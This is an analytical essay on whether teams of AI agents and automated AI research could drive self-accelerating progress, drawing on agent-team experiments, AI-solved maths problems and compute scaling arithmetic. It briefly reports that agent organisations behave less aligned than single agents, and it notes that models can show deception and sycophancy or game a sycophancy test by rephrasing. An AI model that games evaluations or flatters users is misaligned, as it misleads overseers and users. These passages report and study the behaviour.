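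The games were bad in every case. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces made no sense. Giving the agents roles or a chief executive made little difference. According to Anthropic, the agents lacked taste in games. Eighty agents without taste have no better judgment than ten. This fits Naam's argument well, but Sonnet 5 handled large teams much better than Sonnet 4.6 did, which counts against it.

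Teams do better when the work splits naturally and someone can check the results. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working alone on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, so the team found about three times as many flaws per token.

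About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, which was the only part the separate agents were allowed to search. Within the core code, the two methods were roughly equally efficient. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the team kept finding new ones at a nearly constant rate, so its returns had not noticeably diminished by the end. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaws. However, software with many undiscovered flaws is close to an ideal case for parallel work, whereas a hard research problem may have only one solution.

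Teams of agents also seem to suit business tasks. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved in less aligned ways. A company that uses teams of agents to speed up its research could therefore get more work done but have more trouble keeping it within acceptable bounds.

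### The hidden-information test

A team could know more than any of its members, but to benefit from this, members have to share what only they know and the others have to take it seriously. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, and *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts these tasks for groups of language models.

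Anthropic ran its own version with groups of four agents. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties to buy. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the right option won a majority.

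With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of episodes. Four agents voting by coin toss would have produced a correct majority 31 percent of the time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better, at about 85 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared and weighed information. The same problem occurs in human groups, where discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows.

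The result does not mean that groups of agents are always worse than one. The researchers designed the shared facts to mislead, and all the facts fitted easily into one agent's input. When everything fits, a company should give it all to a single agent. The test matters for problems too large for that, such as a research programme with thousands of experiments, where no agent can read everything and the team has to decide which findings to pass on.

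Telling agents to trust each other more would not solve the problem. In a separate test, an agent made decisions using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. An agent that believed every lone dissenter would do well in the hidden-information test and badly in this one. Azhar and Warren blame the failures partly on a lack of institutions, such as reputation and protection for dissenters, that help human groups balance trust and skepticism. They say nobody knows why Mythos 5 did so much better. Its score shows that poor teamwork is not a fixed property of language models.

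### Intelligence as social organisation

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and they reject the idea of a single mind that makes itself ever smarter. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its effects on the economy. They argue that the next explosion will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents.

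Their evidence from AI concerns what happens inside a single model. In earlier work, they found that the chain of thought in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 resembles a debate between perspectives that question and correct each other. This behavior emerged when developers rewarded the models for correct answers, though nobody trained them to debate. Encouraging it made the models more accurate on hard problems.

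This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for large teams. All the perspectives in one chain of thought have access to the same information, while the members of the groups in Anthropic's hidden-information test did not. People in human societies also differ widely in knowledge and experience, while copies of one model are much more alike. Evans and colleagues do not claim that copies alone would be enough, and they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, with roles, rules and structured disagreement, as into the agents themselves.

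In a friendly reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme argues that groups can also make their members more foolish, and that the falling return on investment in academic science suggests collective intelligence does not scale well. The benefits and harms of working in groups might currently cancel out, in which case neither people nor agents would get much further by working in larger ones. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He recommends that both sides investigate the question instead of arguing from analogies with human society, including his own.

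Others think the organisation of agents is already improving quickly. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together. The management scholar Ethan Mollick used to expect that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work by itself. Anthropic's game-building experiment partly supports this view. The roles and hierarchies that people designed hardly helped, but the agents' own arrangements did not produce a good game either.

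Training could change the curves Naam relies on. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says many teams of agents have been ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and expects developers to train future models to cooperate. Such training could reduce duplicated work and make agents better at sharing information that only they have. It could not remove steps that must happen in order or supply a checker where none exists. But even a modest improvement would matter at a large scale. If training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, a million agents would count as about 16,000 researchers instead of 1,000.

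## What have large teams of agents achieved?

The best evidence against Naam comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Smith mentions the result in his introduction to Naam's October essay as a reason agent teams were in the news. Other teams have put two famously difficult proofs into a form that a computer can check. These achievements would still fit Naam's view if a single agent could have reached the same results with enough time.

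### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so the equations would stop describing them at such a "blow-up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can happen. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

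The work began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI gave every open Millennium problem and some others to groups of agents running on an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to settle an "easier" problem, showing that smooth solutions of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) can break down too.

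Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

People steered the agents a good deal. The official problem has four versions, two for proving that fluids always stay smooth and two for disproving it, and staff gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The winning group had this kind of help, and it also got a better model partway through, when a further-trained version became available. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium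 Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

OpenAI does not report giving the problem to a single agent, and the scale of the work explains why. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century without stopping. The true figure is probably lower, because many of them joined late. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably worked alone for long stretches. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", or at least a few hundred dollars per agent.

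Naam could fairly say that the large teams only added speed. The agents did a century of work in four days, and perhaps one agent with a century to spend and a good enough memory would have found the same proof. The Euler result also fits his view that harder problems quickly use up the benefit of extra agents. Euler took about 5,000 agent-hours, so Navier–Stokes may have needed up to 176 times as much work, even with the Euler solution as a starting point. But nobody would have waited a century for one agent, and the additional agents did get the harder problem solved.

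Because the model had also improved, it is difficult to say how much the team contributed. OpenAI started the project partly because its new model had done unusually well on mathematics benchmarks, and a much smaller group might have succeeded a week or two later. The company probably has better evidence than it has published. Its groups varied in size, so a record of how far the smaller ones got on Navier–Stokes would be more useful for judging the value of 10,000 agents than the largest group's success is.

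### Whether the agents had a new idea

Naam leaves open what he calls the harder question, whether teams of agents can produce the "conceptual breakthroughs" that a self-sustaining loop might need. At first sight, a solution to a 90-year-old problem seems to show that they can.

However, the basic approach came from people. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the method the agents used, called forcing, in which an external force helps bring about the blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The official wording of the problem allows an external force, so the agents solved the problem as written. But many experts take the problem to be about a fluid with no force acting on it, and according to Scientific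 American, it is unclear whether anyone can extend the proof to that case.

Buckmaster had a stake in the matter because he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved the Euler problem with an external force before OpenAI's announcement. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's project turned out to be related to them. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first, and says the proofs differ significantly. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

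Completing someone else's strategy can take great ingenuity, and many human breakthroughs have happened that way, but it is weaker evidence of a conceptual breakthrough than the headline suggests. The agents' Euler result may be stronger evidence, because the fluid in it has no external force, so they could not have relied on forcing in the same way. That result took about 100 agents rather than 10,000, so if it did contain a new idea, the idea did not depend on an enormous team.

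Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The problems included Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with Lean-verified proofs of more than 40 pages. The agents criticised and revised each other's work over hours or days. This could be a serious problem for Naam's argument, because a team of weaker models that solves problems none of its members can solve alone has gained more than speed. To establish that the teams did this, Google would need to show that a single Flash agent fails on the same problems even with as many tokens as the whole team used.

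### Checking proofs that people already had

Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. This is much harder than it sounds because a proof in Lean has to include every step, even those that a proof written for people would leave out as obvious. It can also build only on results that others have already formalised, rather than on centuries of published work.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians expected formalising it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised it in 11 days. Anthropic says the novelty is in the verification, since the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument.

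Their first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues had designed at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, which people and agents can work on in parallel.

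The tree lets agents work out of order. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and each relies on the one before. Once someone has stated step 49 exactly, an agent can assume it and prove step 50 while other agents are still proving step 49. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files partly for this reason. In a known proof, most of the important statements are available from the start, so very little of the work has to happen in sequence. A mathematician looking for a new proof does not know in advance which steps it will need.

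A formal statement also makes cooperation easier. Anthropic has found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers. On Prove2Me, the input is a statement and the output is a proof that Lean either accepts or rejects. An agent can build on a result without understanding the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it.

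According to Anthropic's log of the project, on the second day agents proved the order-19 case of a theorem by Barry Mazur about points on elliptic curves, and had about 2,100 theorems in all. They averaged more than 3,000 a day after that and finished with 30,300. The team kept producing many theorems as the project grew, though the count does not reflect how hard each one was.

Peng gave only occasional instructions about priorities, such as saying that one topic "sounds high priority". But Wiles and many other mathematicians had already supplied the ideas, and Peng's group had supplied the method of organisation. Anthropic reports no attempt with a single agent. The project used about six billion output tokens, which one agent would take nearly two years to produce at 100 tokens a second.

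Axiom Math, an AI company that works on mathematics, took on a much longer proof. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), it announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of these groups, from which all finite groups can be built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The human proof runs to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff produced the computer-checked version in 24 days.

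That is about twice as long as Fermat's Last Theorem took, for more than a hundred times as many pages. A contributor to the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024) had anticipated the reason, explaining that Fermat's Last Theorem needs a lot of advanced machinery, whereas the arguments in the classification are far more elementary and only their number puts formalising them beyond people's reach. The contributor suggested making it a standard challenge for AI. Axiom's agents also added to what mathematicians knew by exposing errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Still, Naam would expect more agents to help with a long proof made of simple arguments.

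| Result | Agents | Time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | The basic method, the choice of problem, and sharing of insights between groups |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | dozens | 11 days | The known proof, the platform and occasional priorities |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas |
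| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | The known proof and direction by staff |

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Anthropic's second run comes closest of these cases to testing team size, because it repeated a problem that a smaller team had already solved. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem again without Prove2Me and without a researcher to guide them. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access, and they coordinated through a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

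Anthropic gave the agents the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the earlier team had proved. The milestones divided the proof into parts, as Prove2Me's tree did, but with about 17 agents for every statement, the team had to divide most of the parts further by itself.

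The larger team finished about nine times as fast as the first team. Its proof was one-seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens. The lower token count accounts for a factor of three in speed, and may be due more to the newer model and the head start than to the number of agents. The other factor of three came from the team writing about three times as many tokens per hour. It had at least ten times as many agents, so each agent wrote less than a third as much per hour.

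This clearly shows diminishing returns, even on a problem that is unusually easy to divide among agents. The helpers may have spent time waiting for the lead, for Lean to check files or for other agents' results. The newer model may also write more slowly. How sharply returns diminished depends on the size of the first team, which Anthropic gives only as "dozens". If it had 100 agents, then ten times as many agents produced three times the output, which implies an exponent on team size of just under 0.5. If it had 30, the exponent is only about 0.3. The run therefore supports Naam's view that large teams mostly add speed, but the figures are too imprecise to show whether the returns to team size are far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume.

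Some of the limits were ordinary engineering problems. When Anthropic ran teams of about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this. Such problems can make returns to team size look worse than they will be with better infrastructure.

Software shows a similar pattern when there is a good test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They worked without active human intervention over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux operating system's core for three types of processor. Anthropic's game-building teams, which were up to five times as large, produced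 unplayable games. The compiler agents could check their work by trying to build Linux, but no program could test whether a game was fun.

### AI research with a measurable target

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the feedback loop than the Navier–Stokes proof, which did not improve any AI model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

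A measurable target suits a large team because agents can try different methods at the same time and use a common score to find which works best, without anyone having to read a thousand reports. A score also measures partial progress, so a method that removes a third of the failures can become the starting point for a better one. Small models take little compute to retrain, so chips are less of a bottleneck. The agents also don't need to understand deeply why a method works, as long as it does.

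The returns to trying more methods still diminish. Suppose the quality of the methods follows a bell curve. The best of ten methods is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 1,000 methods to a million therefore helps slightly less than going from ten to 1,000, although it means trying about a thousand times as many additional methods.

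This arithmetic also affects the comparison with people. If 28 researchers contribute one idea each, the best will be about two standard deviations above their average. If agents try 1,000 ideas with the same spread, their best can match the researchers' best even if their average idea is 1.2 standard deviations worse. Agents can therefore beat people by trying more ideas, without having better judgment. That would still be useful research, and it is one way that adding agents makes results better as well as faster.

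Searching through many methods requires accurate scores, because some methods score well by luck. If chance causes half of the variation in scores, the method that scores best out of 1,000 will be only about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, instead of the 3.2 expected if chance played no part. Retesting the leading methods on new data reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the test is flawed. For example, a method might teach a model to avoid the phrases that the test counts as sycophantic while the model continues to flatter people in other words.

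Before the agents began, people had also done an important part of the research: they had identified the failures and found ways to measure them. The word "well-characterized" in the title refers to this work. The result is good evidence that agents can already do one kind of AI research, improving a known score on a small model. It is much weaker evidence that they could decide which failures matter, or find methods that still work on a model many times larger.

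### Naam's proposed test

Naam ends his October essay with a list of things to track and predictions about what he calls a natural experiment, using newly released data from Anthropic. In a natural experiment, researchers compare outcomes using a change in the world that they did not arrange. Naam does not identify the data or state the predictions in his summary of the essay. He also promises to explain what would change his mind.

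The summary does make his general position clear enough to test. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how well agents divide up work. Refuting him would take a series of successes, not just one such as Navier–Stokes. The evidence would be especially strong if a larger team running on the same model kept solving problems that a smaller team could not solve even with more time.

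Two later publications don't settle this. Anthropic published its second Fermat run three weeks after the essay, but that run changed the model and the starting material as well as the number of agents. Naam's November essay compares forecasts with real work using data from OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) on 16 October, three days before Naam's essay. The paper reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. This is about twice the ratio at OpenAI in the same month, though the two companies may count agents' hours differently. Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread through the company, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

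These figures measure productivity, so they don't establish whether more agents solve harder problems, but they do suggest a limit on speed. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The teams that formalised proofs largely avoided this problem because Lean checked their work. Anthropic's employees have no such checker for most of their work, and now spend time building tools to track what their agents are doing.

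## Does each gain in capability cost more than the last?

However many AI agents do research, their work contributes to self-improvement only if it leads to better algorithms and those algorithms lead to more capable models. Naam thinks both steps require more resources as AI advances, and he titled one section of his September essay "Keeping Up the Pace Takes Exponentially More Resources". The best-known evidence for this kind of claim comes from economists' studies of older technologies.

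### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers by dividing R&D spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so spending on equipment counts too. If a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant rate, research productivity would stay level. They found it falling in many fields, including farming and medicine.

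"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" examines semiconductors as its most famous case. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, or growing roughly 35 percent a year. But sustaining that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year.

This evidence strongly supports the idea that steady progress takes growing effort, but it does not show that a feedback loop would be too weak. For chips, the return to research (growth in the technology divided by growth in effort) is 35 ÷ 7, or 5. If chips had done all the research themselves, and each doubling of transistors had doubled the research effort, the loop would have been five times as strong as needed for runaway growth. Growth did not run away because a chip with twice the transistors does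 far less than twice the research, so firms had to hire people and buy equipment.

Comparing chips with AI supports Naam's argument more strongly than the chip figures alone do. Each doubling of transistors went with a rise of only about 15 percent in research effort. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, where the return is about 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency goes with a doubling of research effort. If that rough estimate is right, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much more with each doubling in AI than it did in chip-making.

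### From older software to AI agents

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed methods for estimating how research effort turns into ideas, and applied them to several cases, including software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that work and a 2025 study from Forethought both imply that progress in software and AI algorithms slows if research effort stays fixed and AI does not help.

These estimates describe a period when people did practically all the research, so they cannot show how quickly AIs doing research will run out of ideas. More recent work tests agents directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled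 person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

METR's NanoGPT experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since agents nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and his colleague Manish Shetty explain such results with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents soon take the easy improvements and then find almost nothing more. But METR spent more money on agents, while Anthropic tried better models. Returns to further spending on one model can collapse even though the next model finds many improvements that its predecessor missed. The gain from a better model matters more for the feedback loop.

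A 52-fold speed-up in one part of training can add little to overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training depends on two processes, whose compute requirements add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute, making one 52 times as efficient makes the whole 1.96 times as efficient. Another 52-fold improvement in the same process adds only 2 percent. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its use of the chip. AI progress could therefore come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI is good at improving no longer uses much of the compute.

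### Why capability rises with the logarithm of compute

Better algorithms and more training compute have much the same effect, so researchers often multiply algorithmic efficiency by the amount of compute and call the product effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient and a company uses twice as much compute, its effective compute rises sixfold.

As training compute grows, a language model's error in predicting text falls by a power law. In its simplest form, for the part of the error that training can remove:

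error = constant × compute^(−a)

If a is 0.05, for example, doubling the compute cuts the error by about 3.4 percent, whether the company goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000 or from a million to two million. Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, and a graph of progress against the logarithm of compute is close to a straight line.

One common explanation is that the things a model has yet to learn appear less and less often in text. Basic grammar appears in every paragraph, but a technique from an obscure branch of chemistry may appear in one document in a million. A model needs about ten times as much text to see the same number of examples of something ten times as rare. It also has to be larger to make good use of that text. Training compute depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model, so if both grow tenfold, compute grows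 a hundredfold.

The ECI follows the same pattern. With the slope of 6.5 from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the formula is:

points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

One doubling of effective compute adds 6.5 × 0.69, or about 4.5 points. The next 4.5 points take another doubling, which requires adding twice as much compute as the first did. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record. By this formula, it had a little over twice the effective compute of the previous record holder.

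Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. That pace requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(14/6.5), or about 8.6, every year. If algorithms and chip prices stood still, each 14-point gain would therefore cost more than the last. If a training run costs $100 million today, a run that adds 14 points would cost $860 million, one that adds 28 would cost $7.4 billion, and one that adds 42 would cost $64 billion.

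The factor of 8.6 depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 5 points instead of 6.5, effective compute would have to grow about 16-fold a year, and with a slope of 8, growth of less than sixfold would be enough. Comparing models can also overstate the slope for compute alone, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Unless the analysis separates the two, it counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute.

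Costs are rising sharply for companies at the frontier, but the price of any fixed level of performance is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

### Can the supply of compute keep up?

Better algorithms provide part of the growth, so companies don't need 8.6 times as many chips each year. The table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency has to grow to keep the ECI rising by 14 points a year, for several rates of growth in training compute.

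| If training compute grows as fast as | Growth per year | ECI points from compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 10.5 | 1.7-fold |
| All AI computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7.8 | 2.6-fold |
| New AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 6.0 | 3.4-fold |
| Nothing (a fixed supply) | none | 0 | 8.6-fold |

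The estimate for training runs comes from Epoch AI. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the estimate for total capacity, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the figure for new chips. The new-chip figure is down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues, who add that a further slowdown since then is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

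Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if the leading companies take a larger share of that supply. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This cannot last, because a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have all of it within five years if its compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold.

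None of this implies that progress is about to stall. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, and training compute grows 2.5-fold, the ECI should rise by about 13 points a year, which is almost the current trend. But if efficiency has been tripling while training runs grew fivefold each year, the ECI should have risen by more than 17 points a year, well above the trend. Either the slope is too high or one of the inputs has been growing more slowly than estimated. Data on the compute behind recent models are scarce, so outsiders can't tell which.

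### Better AI to keep the same pace

Naam, citing Anthropic, says that companies may need more powerful AI just to maintain their pace, and the table makes this point more precise. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to make up for it. That would more than double its growth rate, and with a return to research of 1, research effort would also have to grow more than twice as fast. A company that could not hire people that quickly would have to get the extra effort from AI.

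Anthropic instead presents its evidence as a sign that AI is improving faster. It reports that the length of tasks models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. AI could be both making up for slower growth in other inputs and speeding up progress somewhat.

A steady pace is therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop is. Suppose outside research effort starts growing half as fast as before, while the loop strengthens from 0 to 0.5. A loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the growth that outside inputs alone produce, so the pace ends up where it started. Someone looking only at the ECI would see no acceleration and might conclude that AI was contributing nothing. Separating the two effects requires data on inputs as well as results. Even researchers with access to Anthropic's internal evidence find this difficult. METR's *Independent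 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Longer thinking

A company can also improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each task, which takes more inference compute but no new training. The returns are logarithmic here too. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 study that each ECI point takes 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. At that rate, doubling the compute adds 2.3 to 4.6 points, and a full year's progress of 14 points would take 8 to 67 times as much compute on every task.

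Supply is growing more slowly than that. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. If companies spent all of the increase on longer thinking, it would be worth about 5 to 10 points. But they would have none of it left for new users or additional agents, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply.

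Longer thinking also delays results. Ten doublings turn one minute of thought into 17 hours, and ten more turn that into almost two years, for the same number of additional points. Faster chips help, and agents can do some of the thinking in parallel, but a company that needs results to guide its next experiment can't wait two years for them. The 2023 study predates reasoning models, which may gain more from each doubling or keep gaining for longer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

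### The choice of scale

This arithmetic treats one ECI point as the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Critics of the argument from diminishing returns can dispute this. If each point adds more usefulness than the last, a steady rise in the score could be an exponential rise in usefulness.

In chess, whether returns appear to diminish depends on how playing strength is measured. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed out that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and took this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of the time, or at odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and 500 points means about 18 to 1. The same progress is therefore a straight line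 on the Elo scale and an exponential curve on a scale of odds, and both graphs are correct.

The ECI is constructed similarly. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, so each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success by a factor that depends on the benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, and going from 160 to 170 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 130 to 140. This is also a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that there is not enough support for the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. On a scale like the ECI, "orders of magnitude more intelligent" also has no definite meaning.

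The next table applies several measures to the same growth in effective compute, 8.6-fold a year. Returns are diminishing if doubling effective compute less than doubles the measure, and increasing if it more than doubles the measure. The figures for OpenAI are extrapolated from its published success rates between March and October.

| Measure of capability | Growth per year | Effect of doubling effective compute |
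|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 14 points | 4.5 points |
| Exponential of the ECI score | 1.2 million-fold | 91 times |
| Task length on benchmarks, doubling every four months | 8-fold | 1.95 times |
| Length of OpenAI's own tasks at 50 percent success | about 5-fold | 1.7 times |
| Length of OpenAI's own tasks at 80 percent success | about 1.6-fold | 1.16 times |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3-fold | 1.4 times |

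The second row uses the scale from Cunningham and colleagues' model. The data are the same as in the first row, but on this scale returns to compute increase sharply. The millionfold gain in a year comes from a convenient choice of units and doesn't show that AI became a million times as useful.

Task length is a useful measure of capability because people can understand it without a statistical model. On benchmarks, doubling effective compute has nearly doubled the length of task a model can complete, so returns are almost constant. Anthropic concedes that such exponential curves may later flatten into S-curves, but considers this unlikely because it has not seen any of its own measures start to flatten.

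Naam discusses this in the section of his November essay headed "Is ECI exponential?". The data he presents there on real work are the best available check on the benchmarks. At 80 percent success, doubling effective compute has lengthened the tasks that agents can do at OpenAI by only 16 percent, which would be a steeply diminishing return. At 50 percent success, which impossible or unclear requests distort less, the increase is about 70 percent. That is only a mildly diminishing return, and the length of tasks that agents can do is growing exponentially. Naam therefore has good reason to reject a forecast that converts ECI scores directly into years of human work, but his data do not show that the usefulness of AI is levelling off.

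The financial evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is close to the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute. By this measure, a dollar of compute brings in about as much revenue as it used to. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Revenue and productivity also depend on how quickly customers adopt AI, so neither measures capability alone.

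The test for self-sustaining acceleration avoids most of this difficulty, because the loop strength is the same on any scale of capability. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, the two elasticities that involve capability are 6.5 and 0.087. On a scale based on the length of benchmark tasks, they are about 0.97 and 0.58. Their product is 0.56 in both cases.

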